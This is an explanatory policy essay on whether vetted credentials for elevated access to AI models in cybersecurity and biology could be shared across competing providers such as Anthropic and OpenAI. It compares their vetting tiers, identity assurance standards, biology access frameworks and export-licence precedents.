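# Could verified credentials for elevated AI access work across competing providers?

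## How AI companies grant elevated access today

Elevated access is permission to use an AI model with fewer refusals than the public gets, or a model unavailable to the public, for work that could also do harm. The main programmes cover cybersecurity and biology. Applicants, who range from lone researchers to large banks, tell the AI company who they are and what they want to do. The company checks their answers and, if satisfied, loosens some restrictions on their accounts.

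Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, both run programmes that grant elevated access. Each does its own vetting, so a security firm approved by one must be vetted again by the other. Whether a single verified credential could replace the second vetting without making any company's models easier to abuse depends a good deal on what each company checks now.

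### Why the same request can be defensive or harmful

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. In a penetration test, a system's owner agrees to an attack to learn whether exploits work against the system. The tester and a criminal do nearly the same things in nearly the same order, but the tester has permission, which an AI company can't tell from the text of a request. When OpenAI announced its first vetting pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it gave the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in a responsible repair or a break-in.

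Providers (companies that offer access to an AI model) have two defences that look only at the request. They train the model to refuse plainly malicious instructions, and they run classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch the traffic and flag or block what looks dangerous. Providers have made classifiers more precise, but this helps people whose requests only sounded dangerous much more than professionals whose requests really are ambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update cut the number of times a biology question sent the user to a less capable model by about 85%. The people who gained were mostly asking about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* noted that virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the switch, which left the model unusable for professional research or drug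 development. The pattern was similar in cybersecurity a few weeks later. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised users of its coding tool around 60% fewer interruptions per session, but it continued to divert penetration testing and exploit writing to other models.

So providers also consider who is asking. Anthropic sells what is in effect one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to people and organisations the company has vetted.

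Some users can benefit from elevated capabilities without being vetted. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. A customer who receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch, has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic therefore runs Mythos inside a code-scanning tool whose users never prompt the model during a scan. Fewer people then need vetting, but the tool is not much use to penetration testers, whose work requires steering the model.

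Knowing that a user is a scientist does not necessarily show what their research is for. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported such weapons.

### Identity, eligibility and authorisation

"Vetting" covers three questions that need different evidence. Identity is who you are, which a passport can establish. Eligibility is whether you qualify, which a professional accreditation or a record of published security research might show. Authorisation is what you may do now, with which model and against which system. A penetration tester needs authorisation from the provider to use the model with fewer restrictions, and from the target's owner to attack it. If a bank permits a test of its payment servers for two weeks in March, a tester who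 continues in April is breaking the law, even though their qualifications haven't changed.

Identity checks are the strongest part of the current programmes. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a physical government photo ID, and the company may also ask for a live selfie taken with a phone. OpenAI's checks include a government ID and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Both companies use the vendor Persona, according to Biometric Update (for OpenAI) and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* (for Anthropic). Persona may therefore examine the same passport twice, because neither company's application instructions include a way to reuse the first result.

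Even after an identity check, a thief who steals a vetted researcher's password gets the researcher's access. To prevent this, OpenAI requires individual members to use a hardware passkey. A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password, and a hardware passkey is stored on a small physical device that the user plugs in or taps. The device must have current certification under FIDO2, an industry standard for sign-in, and must send signed information about its model when the user registers it. A passkey saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager does not count. The private key on the physical device, by contrast, cannot leave it, so nobody can copy the key or trick the owner into revealing it.

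Existing individual members had until 1 October 2026 to comply, though Biometric Update had earlier given the date as 1 September. Someone who later removes their last qualifying key can lose approval, and must then repeat the identity check and reapply with no guarantee of success. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply. Any company that relied on OpenAI's checks would have wanted to know about the fault and the withdrawals promptly.

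A credential is a signed digital statement that a person or organisation has been checked and found to meet stated conditions. The issuer carries out the check and signs the credential, the holder is the person or organisation it describes, and a relying provider accepts a credential issued by someone else. With a passport, the state is the issuer, the traveller is the holder, and the border officer relies on it. A credential's scope is the uses, systems and period for which it is valid.

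In these terms, Anthropic and OpenAI each act as an issuer only for themselves. When an application succeeds, the company changes a setting on the customer's account, so the customer has no credential to present to another provider.

### The two cybersecurity programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI both divide elevated access into tiers, each with its own permitted uses and entry requirements. Anthropic had a single tier until October 2026. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now sets out three: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. (A red team attacks systems, with permission, to expose their weaknesses.) OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red, plus a separate approval for its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber.

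| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, attack detection, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit and attack-tool development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
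| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None set |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Sorting vulnerabilities, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Organisations, governments and adult individuals | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Business and enterprise organisations | Not stated | Not stated |
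| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red work with a specialised model | Daybreak Red organisations | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's Defense Access and Red Team Access resemble OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, but the companies divide their tiers differently. Anthropic's tiers all cover the same models, including Mythos, and differ in the kind of work they allow, while OpenAI's differ largely in which models have relaxed safeguards. A Blue customer gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards until the organisation has Red. Approval for defensive work therefore gives different access at each company. A malware analyst with the entry tier at both could use Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, but would still have OpenAI's standard safeguards on Astra.

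Some uses stay off limits for everyone. In all three tiers, Anthropic bars mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. OpenAI bars compromising a system without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given.

Anthropic's user limits are stricter than they appear in the table. In its developer console, every administrator of the customer's account counts toward the limit, even if they do no testing. If the organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose elevated access until it reduces the number of users. For the two upper tiers, the organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application. OpenAI publishes no numerical limit and leaves administrators to restrict access by role or project.

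The two companies differ most in the evidence they ask for. Anthropic largely spells out what it accepts. An in-house red team must prove that its employer has a real security programme. It can do so with a current certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 (the international standard for managing information security), a SOC 2 Type II report (an auditor's report on how a company's controls worked over a period), or a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, give its approximate size, confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and show its skill through individual certifications, public work or a redacted report. Most of these approvals will not exist yet when the team applies, so the confirmation is a promise about future tests.

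OpenAI asks more open-ended questions. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security capabilities and the work they want to do, and to supply "verification or trust information". OpenAI also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. No outside body could certify that, because it is a judgement about where OpenAI wants its models to do good.

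Anthropic exercises similar discretion. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave reasons Anthropic might reject an organisation even after confirming its identity. Anthropic considers the applicant's legal environment, whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel the applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant's customers are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

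Anthropic sets stricter security requirements for higher tiers and relies on organisations to attest that they meet them. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replacement every seven days of API keys, the secret strings that let programs use the model. From 15 December 2026, the sign-in method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will be prohibited. Red Team Access adds accounts on the company's own domain, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Anthropic's application requirements for that tier call for weekly replacement of API keys, but its set-up instructions prohibit API keys altogether, so a careful applicant would plan to work without them. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

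OpenAI's published hardware-key rule applies to individuals, while organisations go through a separate onboarding process. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI verifies the customer's security set-up before granting access and accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

Data retention worries many security teams, because their prompts may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in their own systems. Some large customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no record of prompts or answers. Anthropic requires retention in its programme so that it can look for misuse, except for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It is also preparing a system in which eligible customers store the records in cloud infrastructure they control. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero retention, and a project that has zero retention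 must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

### The biology programmes

In biology, companies mainly vet institutions. OpenAI has added several routes over time, and they overlap a little. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, after OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls. A second route, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers the company's general-purpose models. A third covers GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life sciences research. API access to this model requires an eligibility review and approval of the organisation, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind*. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offered to sponsor access for developers of defensive tools, such as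 software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, and extended access to select US government and allied partners with public health missions.

The form for the general-purpose models shows most clearly what OpenAI wants to know. The applicant must show a verifiable identity, an affiliation, and the authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research purpose must fit the institution's mission, which is a sensible test because a vaccine institute has an obvious reason to ask about viral proteins and an advertising agency doesn't. Approved uses include therapeutics, diagnostics, regulatory work and supervised teaching. The organisation also declares its internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, checks on insiders, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and it accepts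 liability for third-party claims arising from misuse.

OpenAI's form for biologists relies heavily on what institutions report about themselves. Anthropic's cyber programme can rely on accreditation bodies that were assessing security testers before frontier AI models existed, but OpenAI's form has no comparable list of outside proofs.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic had enrolled a first group of participants, and the model was available only to a set of US organisations. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company invites life sciences researchers to apply. Approval for security work does not change Anthropic's biology safeguards, and approval for life sciences work changes only those safeguards, so a company that designs drugs and also runs a red team needs both approvals.

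### What already carries over

Part of the present system closely resembles portability. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing, and all three sell access to Claude. A customer that Anthropic has approved can turn on the same access tier through any of them, with some exceptions on Amazon.

The customer's administrator signs in to Anthropic's verification portal and enters the number of the company's cloud account. The administrator then completes a task inside that account that only someone who controls it could do. On Amazon's cloud, the administrator creates a special role; on Google's, runs a command that the portal supplies; and on Microsoft's, deploys a Claude model and then runs commands. Anthropic checks the result, and the administrator turns on the approved tier for that account. This is a small working example of holder binding, a technical check that whoever presents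 a credential is its rightful holder.

This arrangement is a weaker precedent for cooperation between rival model makers than it appears. The cloud companies are selling Anthropic's model, and Anthropic decides who gets elevated access and is responsible for the result. None of the cloud companies has relaxed the restrictions on its own models based on a competitor's approval.

There are two exceptions, in which an approval extends only as far as Anthropic's ability to monitor use. Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon service that sells access to models, does not yet support human review of the warnings that Anthropic's automated safeguards raise. Anthropic requires that review by default, so only organisations with a data retention exemption can use the programme there. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and each location.

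Bedrock also sells OpenAI's models, including versions for Daybreak Blue and Red. A security team could in principle use both companies' restricted models through one Amazon account, with one bill, but it would still need two approvals.

The other thing that carries over is outside proof. A testing firm that applies for Red Team Access can satisfy Anthropic's specific evidence requirement with any one of these, in its own name:

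- accreditation from CREST, an international body that assesses security testing companies, from CHECK, a British government scheme, or as a FedRAMP assessor of cloud services for the US government
- full membership of FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams
- authority to assign numbers in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities
- recent credit in that catalogue for finding a flaw

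Anthropic prefers links to registries it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. It does not re-examine testers whom CREST has assessed, so in that narrow respect it already relies on CREST as a credential issuer.

Credentials can be portable to three degrees. With shared evidence, the weakest form, the applicant shows the same documents to each provider, and each reviews them from scratch. With shared review, one body checks the facts and each provider makes its own decision about access. With shared approval, the strongest form, one decision to grant access binds every participating provider. A CREST listing falls between the first two because CREST has checked one important fact, but Anthropic reviews the rest itself and does not guarantee access to firms that meet the listed criteria.

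### Where approval stops

Approval is tied to the customer's own account. Anthropic counts a company's Claude account and its developer console account as two organisations, and each needs its own application. OpenAI's approval through its API also covers ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only for the organisation, workspace and project named in the approval. Approval also does not pass between a company and its contractors. If a bank hires outside testers, Anthropic expects the testing firm to apply for itself.

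Elevated access is also limited to the provider that grants it. *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes how Liu, a practitioner already enrolled in OpenAI's cyber programme, found Anthropic's programme similar and applied separately to join it.

For a firm the duplication is heavier. Imagine a penetration-testing company with forty testers and a CREST accreditation, which wants Red Team Access from Anthropic, and Daybreak Red with GPT-6 Cyber from OpenAI. At each company it goes through roughly these steps:

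1. An administrator sets up an eligible business account and submits the application.
2. The firm establishes that it exists and that the applicant may act for it. Anthropic wants its legal name, address and registration number, and details of the person applying.
3. It describes its security work and how it would use the model.
4. It shows that it is competent. The CREST listing will do for Anthropic. OpenAI may ask about capabilities and trust, without naming a document that would settle the matter.
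5. It meets the security conditions, by attestation at Anthropic and through OpenAI's onboarding and checks.
6. It accepts the provider's rules on misuse.
7. It waits for a decision.
8. An administrator turns access on for the right people, because at both companies approval alone changes nothing for a business customer of this kind.

The firm must complete these eight steps with each company, plus one extra step for each, for a total of eighteen. OpenAI decides separately on access to GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic decides separately on work for clients, which is all this firm does. Anthropic accepts the client-work application only after approving the firm for internal use, so even if both reviews met their targets, the firm would wait about three weeks before it could use Claude's less restricted mode for clients.

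A shared credential could remove only some of the repetition. Steps 2, 3 and 4 cover facts about the firm that are the same for every provider, except for how it will use each model. In step 5, phishing-resistant sign-in is also a property of the firm, but a list of approved network addresses is specific to one provider's product. Opening an account, accepting terms and switching on users would still have to be done separately for each provider under almost any scheme, and the wait would shrink only if reviewers trusted the credential enough to skip work. At most, a credential would replace three or four of the eight steps, though probably the ones that take a reviewer longest.

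Access rules are hardest to match across companies when a firm works on its clients' systems. Anthropic treats testing a customer's system as external use, which it calls a managed service. The customer may receive only finished deliverables that the firm's staff have reviewed, and an officer of the firm must sign off on the application. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use but allows work on any system the user is explicitly authorised to test. It sends firms with customer-facing workflows to a separate partner programme. On a plain reading, forty testers under contract who run the model themselves against a client's network count as internal users at OpenAI and external users at Anthropic. A credential marked "approved for internal use" would therefore cover the firm's main business at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

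## What a shared credential would have to certify

The label "approved for internal use" may be even less useful to other providers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use. Forty testers who attack clients' networks for a living may therefore fall outside Daybreak after all, even though OpenAI allows authorised testing of other people's systems. The label records one company's conclusion under its own rules. Wherever it can, a shared credential should instead carry the underlying facts (who employs the testers, who runs the model, whose network they attack), so that each provider can apply its own rules to them. Some of these facts stay true for years and others for a fortnight, and no single body can confirm them all.

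### Eight claims and who can confirm them

| Claim | Who can confirm it | When it goes stale | Same meaning to every provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | The state, or a business register | Rarely | Yes |
| Employer | The employer | The day the person leaves | Mostly, except for contractors |
| Professional competence | Certifying bodies, clients, peers | Over a year or more | Partly, because each sets its own bar |
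| Legitimate purpose | The holder, and to some extent their institution | When the project changes | No |
| Authority over the systems to be tested | The systems' owner | When the agreed test ends | The permission does, but it covers one job |
| Security of the holder's accounts | The holder's administrators, and each provider for its own product | Whenever someone changes a setting | Partly |
| Nationality | The state | Rarely | The fact does, its consequences don't |
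| Expiry | The issuer | On a fixed date | The date does, but the rules behind it may change sooner |

Legal identity is the easiest fact for providers to share, because a passport check establishes the same thing at any company. Employment also means nearly the same thing everywhere, but it can end overnight, and only the employer knows immediately. An issuer that checks for an institutional email address relies on the institution to close old accounts, but some universities let graduates keep theirs for life.

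Competence lasts longer, though providers may disagree about how much is enough. A small testing firm without an accreditation can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months. Another provider could reuse this evidence for some months if it agreed that two certified testers were enough. The evidence is weak on honesty, because criminals with the right skills can also pass the exams.

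Purpose is much harder to certify because only the holder really knows it. An institution can judge whether the stated purpose is plausible, and a provider can watch whether later use fits it, but both are inferring. Purpose is also specific to a project. A laboratory may have good reason to model an influenza protein in spring, but that reason doesn't automatically extend to a different virus in autumn.

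Authority to test a target is the narrowest thing a credential would have to certify. Only the target's owner can grant it, and only for named systems and dates, so no issuer could certify it a year ahead. A client could sign a statement for each job, but the provider would still need to know that the signatory controls the network. One solution might be for the client to complete a task on the system it wants tested, similar to those Anthropic sets administrators when they link a cloud account.

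Some security facts describe the holder, such as a tester's ownership of a certified hardware key, while others describe one provider's product, such as whether the tester has registered the key with that service. A passport proves a holder's nationality, but providers and governments attach different consequences to nationality, as they do to the country where a company is registered.

A single expiry date is therefore awkward. If the credential lasts as long as its most durable claim, it will remain valid for people who have changed jobs, and if it lasts only as long as a penetration test, the firm must renew it every few weeks. Separate dates for separate claims would work better, with a durable credential for identity and competence and a short-lived statement for each job. Even then, eligibility rules can change while the holder's circumstances stay the same. When a fault forced OpenAI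 to ask some Daybreak users to verify themselves again, it told them it would apply its current eligibility requirements, so their earlier approval did not guarantee a new one.

### Stating how strong a check was

A relying provider also needs to know how thoroughly the issuer checked the applicant. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, provides a common vocabulary for checks on people in the fourth revision of its digital identity guidelines. Federal agencies must apply the guidelines, and other organisations may adopt them. The guidelines have three separate scales, and NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* defines each level by the attacks it should stop.

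| Level | Identity (is this a real person, and the right one?) | Authentication (is the same person signing in?) | Federation (can another organisation trust the message about them?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits mass attacks and invented identities | Deters attacks on passwords | Protects against forged messages |
| 2 | Limits targeted attacks, basic forgery and stolen documents | Requires a second factor and offers phishing-resistant options | Also protects against genuine messages that an attacker inserts into the wrong session |
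| 3 | Limits sophisticated forgery and deception | Requires phishing resistance and protects against a breach of the sign-in service | Also protects against a compromised identity provider |

The relying party sets the identity, authentication and federation levels separately, according to the harm an impostor could do. For example, a provider could require identity level 2, authentication level 3 and federation level 2, and any issuer would know which requirements it had to meet.

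NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* grades identity documents as fair, strong or superior. One strong document is enough for level 1. Level 2 requires two strong documents, one strong and one fair, or a single superior one. A passport with a chip can count as superior, but only if the checker verifies the chip's digital signature. If the checker only inspects it, the passport counts as strong at best, so the same passport can support level 2 at one company and only level 1 at another. Anthropic's check on individuals relies on a single photo ID, and under NIST's rules an ordinary driver's licence presented alone would reach no higher than level 1. Level 3 requires a trained agent to meet the applicant on site and collect a biometric, such as a fingerprint or facial image.

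Credentials at the same level can rest on different identity checks. An issuer can reach level 2 by automated face matching, by digital evidence such as a signed credential in a phone wallet, or without automated biometrics, for example by posting a code to a confirmed address, where a relative could intercept it. NIST therefore requires issuers that offer several routes to tell relying parties which one they used, and a credential for elevated access would need the same disclosure.

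The scales cover much less than an AI company needs to know. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) limits the identity scale to natural persons, so the scale cannot grade a check on a company. It also excludes decisions about whether someone is suitable for a service or entitled to it. Its core attributes are name, date of birth, address and a government identifier. Nationality is not among them, although an issuer may collect more attributes after assessing the privacy risk. A level 3 credential would give a provider excellent grounds to believe that it was dealing with a particular Maria Santos, without giving it any reason to believe that she should have an exploit-writing model.

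### What each form of portability saves and risks

Shared evidence saves the applicant some work and the providers almost none. A careless reviewer's mistakes affect only the company where they work. But each company accumulates copies of passports, client references and test reports, any of which could leak.

With shared review, providers don't each have to check the same facts. OpenAI already separates verifying an organisation from deciding whether to admit it. The vendor Persona first verifies the business, and OpenAI then makes its own eligibility and suitability checks before deciding on Blue, Red or both. Anthropic also uses Persona, at least for individual users. If a firm could authorise Persona to share its finding that the firm exists with both companies, each could use that finding and still decide whom to admit. But an error in the finding would affect every provider that relied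 on it.

Shared approval would save applicants the most time, because they would wait for only one decision. But applicants would go to whichever member had the easiest process, and that member's standards would in effect become everyone's. Providers would also lose their discretion, because they would have to either drop tests such as OpenAI's interest in the wider security ecosystem or impose them on every member.

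Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer wrongly admits one malicious applicant in fifty, and that reviewers' errors are independent. A malicious applicant who applies to two providers separately gets into at least one about 4% of the time and into both 0.04% of the time. With a single shared approval, the same applicant gets into both 2% of the time and otherwise into neither, so sharing halves the chance of getting in anywhere but makes getting into both fifty times as likely. Sharing therefore hurts an attacker who needs only one good model, but helps one who wants to combine several or to switch when one company bans them. The real difference between separate and shared approval is smaller, because two companies that use the same identity vendor and trust the same accreditations will often make the same mistakes.

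### Know Your Scientist

Biologists have no equivalent of CREST, but two proposals from early 2026 offer other ways to establish that they are legitimate. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their own people, because software can't yet reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous. A provider that screens only outputs will therefore miss threats that don't resemble known ones. Banks had a comparable problem with money laundering and dealt with it by checking customers' identities and then monitoring their accounts.

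The scheme's three "tiers" are layers of defence that apply together, unlike the access tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. In the first, the researcher applies through a home institution, such as a university, hospital or corporate laboratory. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and role, judges whether the proposed use is legitimate, and checks government exclusion lists such as the US Treasury's sanctions list. The organisation that runs the model, called the host, keeps a list of institutions whose endorsements it accepts.

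In the second layer, the host's software compares outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a researcher who declared work on influenza vaccines generates an output resembling a viral protein, a reviewer can confirm the purpose and let the work continue. The same output from someone who declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes leads to a closer investigation. The third layer checks for patterns over time, such as repeated flags or unusual hours of access. Software flags these patterns, but a person decides whether to suspend anyone.

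The second and third layers require the host to know the researcher's declared purpose in some detail. If a credential certified only "legitimate researcher", the host would have nothing to compare the outputs with. Because a declared purpose doesn't transfer well between hosts, the researcher would have to declare it afresh to each one.

Under this arrangement, the institution vets the researcher and each host decides how far to trust the institution. Hosts might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research under established oversight, a good compliance record or an existing relationship. They would ask more of an institution whose researchers want to design whole genomes than of one whose researchers want to use a small protein model. An endorsement that satisfies one host may therefore not satisfy another. Feldman and colleagues point to a precedent in the US Federal Select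 Agent Program, which governs laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The government sets the rules on who is barred and assesses individuals' security risk, while the registered institution controls access day to day. This is encouraging evidence that institutions can do this work under legal supervision. The proposed arrangement would be voluntary at first, and the paper reports no trial of it.

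### NTI's managed-access framework

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, would base access checks on the risk of the tool. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts specialised biology models into four risk levels and matches the checks to the level. The framework draws on six case studies, interviews with fifteen other people and a workshop in September 2025.

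| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with others | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
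| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Above level 1, API access requires one step less checking than a download. With an API, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, so it can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. Anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards and share the model with others.

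Each level of certification adds checks to the previous one. To qualify as an identifiable, legitimate user, a person needs a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, the person also needs a firmer identity check, such as a video call or government ID, and some link to the scientific community, such as publications or an employer with a relevant mission. Verifying a specific project also requires grant documents, evidence of institutional oversight, or a conversation with a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that make DNA to order often go further for risky sequences and ask for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer.

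Any developer could reuse the lower checks, because they concern the person. The highest check concerns one project's need for one tool, so a second developer with a different tool would have to repeat it. Less of the vetting therefore carries over as the access gets riskier, which is also when vetting costs most. This is less of a problem for access through an API, where users need only a reason, even for the riskiest tools. Anthropic and OpenAI sell that kind of access, but the framework covers specialised biology tools, not general-purpose models.

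Carter and Butchello acknowledge that nobody has established best practice for assigning the levels, so two developers could rate similar tools differently and ask the same scientist for different proof. Yassif, writing for NTI the month after the framework appeared, promised clearly defined risk tiers and a platform to demonstrate managed access. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic objected that promotion committees reward scientists for releasing models openly but mostly give no credit for a managed release, which also leaves the laboratory with hosting costs for years. A shared credential would reduce vetting costs, but it wouldn't change what the committees reward.

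### Independent researchers and careless institutions

Under Know Your Scientist, a computational biologist who left a university post, works alone and still publishes would need an institution to sponsor her. The sponsor must vet her, oversee her work and accept damage to its own reputation if she misuses the model. It gets little in return, so a cautious university lawyer would probably refuse. Feldman and colleagues would treat that refusal as a further signal of risk. This looks like a mistake, because the university may only be avoiding liability. If hosts shared those signals, a few routine refusals could count against her with all of them.

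She would fare better under NTI's framework, where membership of a relevant group can stand in for an employer, publications can show that she belongs to the scientific community, and a reasonable explanation can fill gaps. She could plausibly use even a level 4 tool through an API, though she would struggle to produce the project documents for a download. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person to evaluate applicants' evidence because automated checks would be too rigid. NIST's guidelines contain a similar exception for identity, under which a trained "trusted referee" can decide the case of someone who lacks the usual documents and an "applicant reference" can vouch for who that person is. An issuer of shared credentials could copy both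 roles, but somebody would have to pay for the referees' time.

Suppose a university signs every request its staff submit. If providers vet separately, each has some chance of noticing, but with a shared credential, one careless signature helps the researcher at every provider that trusts the university. Know Your Scientist proposes that an institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users can lose access altogether, with a shared exclusion list to alert other hosts. But this penalty comes after the misuse, and hosts might hesitate to impose it on a large university because it would punish thousands of innocent biologists. The scheme also leaves appeals to each host. The monitoring layers are probably the better protection, since they work whether or not the institution did its job. Feldman and colleagues concede that front institutions set up by a state would be even harder to catch.

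NTI's checks give partial protection because some of them, such as a video call or a look at someone's publications, don't depend on the employer's diligence, though a call to a colleague about the project does. A credential should therefore record who confirmed each claim and how, as NIST requires issuers to disclose their route to level 2. A provider could then accept a university's confirmation of employment and still do its own check of the person's purpose.

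### Mapping one provider's tiers onto another's

Suppose the forty-tester firm already has Anthropic's Red Team Access, with approval for client work, and now wants Daybreak Red. The two tiers cover much the same work, but only Anthropic's explicitly includes developing offensive tools. Building a general attack framework is therefore clearly within the scope of Red Team Access, but only arguably within that of Daybreak Red.

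OpenAI could safely reuse several of the facts behind Anthropic's approval. The firm's registration, the applicant's authority to act for it and the CREST accreditation mean the same at both companies, and OpenAI could check a public register to confirm that the accreditation was still current. Reusing these facts would replace most of what Persona does for OpenAI and some of the evidence of competence.

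The security claims would carry over in part. Anthropic doesn't require single sign-on for Red Team Access, but OpenAI requires it in every organisation or workspace that uses Daybreak Red. A credential would reveal this gap only if it listed each control rather than just the tier's name. The firm also attested to Anthropic that it runs background checks on its staff. If a credential repeated that claim without saying it came from the firm, OpenAI might mistake it for something an outsider had verified.

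OpenAI would still have to decide for itself whether the planned work suits its models, whether testing for clients belongs in Daybreak or in its partner programme, and whether the firm should also have access to GPT-6 Cyber. Whichever model the firm used, its permission to attack a particular client's network would need to be confirmed for each job.

The mapping is more dangerous in the other direction, with Anthropic accepting OpenAI's approvals. Daybreak Blue leaves standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) promises every tier, including Defense Access, which looks like Blue's natural equivalent, access to the company's most capable models, including new ones as they arrive. If Anthropic treated the two as equivalent, it would open Mythos to people OpenAI had never approved to use its own strongest models with relaxed safeguards.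 Anthropic also couldn't infer Specialized Access from any Daybreak approval, because that tier has no published counterpart at OpenAI and the US government takes part in its review.

Access to a rival's upper tier is much better evidence that a firm qualifies for a provider's own lower tier. Anthropic already does something similar within its programme, where an applicant for Red Team Access who qualifies for Defense Access gets it while the review continues. OpenAI could likewise rely on the firm's Red Team Access to grant it Blue provisionally for its internal work, and take longer to decide on Red while the firm set up single sign-on.

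## Export licences and government lists of approved users

The US government already vets customers on behalf of competing suppliers when it controls exports of sensitive technology. For eighteen days in June 2026, it also applied export control law to two of Anthropic's models. Most export licences cover one supplier's sales to one customer. A much rarer kind of approval is granted to the customer, and any supplier may use it, so it is the closer precedent for a shared credential.

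### How an export licence works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it (the end user) and what they will use it for (the end use). An American company can send an ordinary laptop to most of the world without a licence, but may need one if it knows the buyer will use the laptop to design missiles.

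To apply for a licence, the exporter gives the item's classification, quantity and value, and identifies the companies that will handle it on the way, the end user and the specific end use. BIS shares applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can object or ask for conditions, such as a ban on resale. A licence usually lasts four years and permits only the transactions described in the application. BIS can suspend or revoke it without notice.

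A licence therefore ties the customer's identity to a declared purpose, which is what an AI company would most like to know. But one supplier's licence doesn't cover another supplier, even when the same officials review both applications. If two American toolmakers want to sell similar machines to the same factory, each needs its own licence, and the officials examine the factory twice. If AI access worked this way, Anthropic and OpenAI would each apply for permission to serve the forty-tester firm, and the firm would answer the same questions twice.

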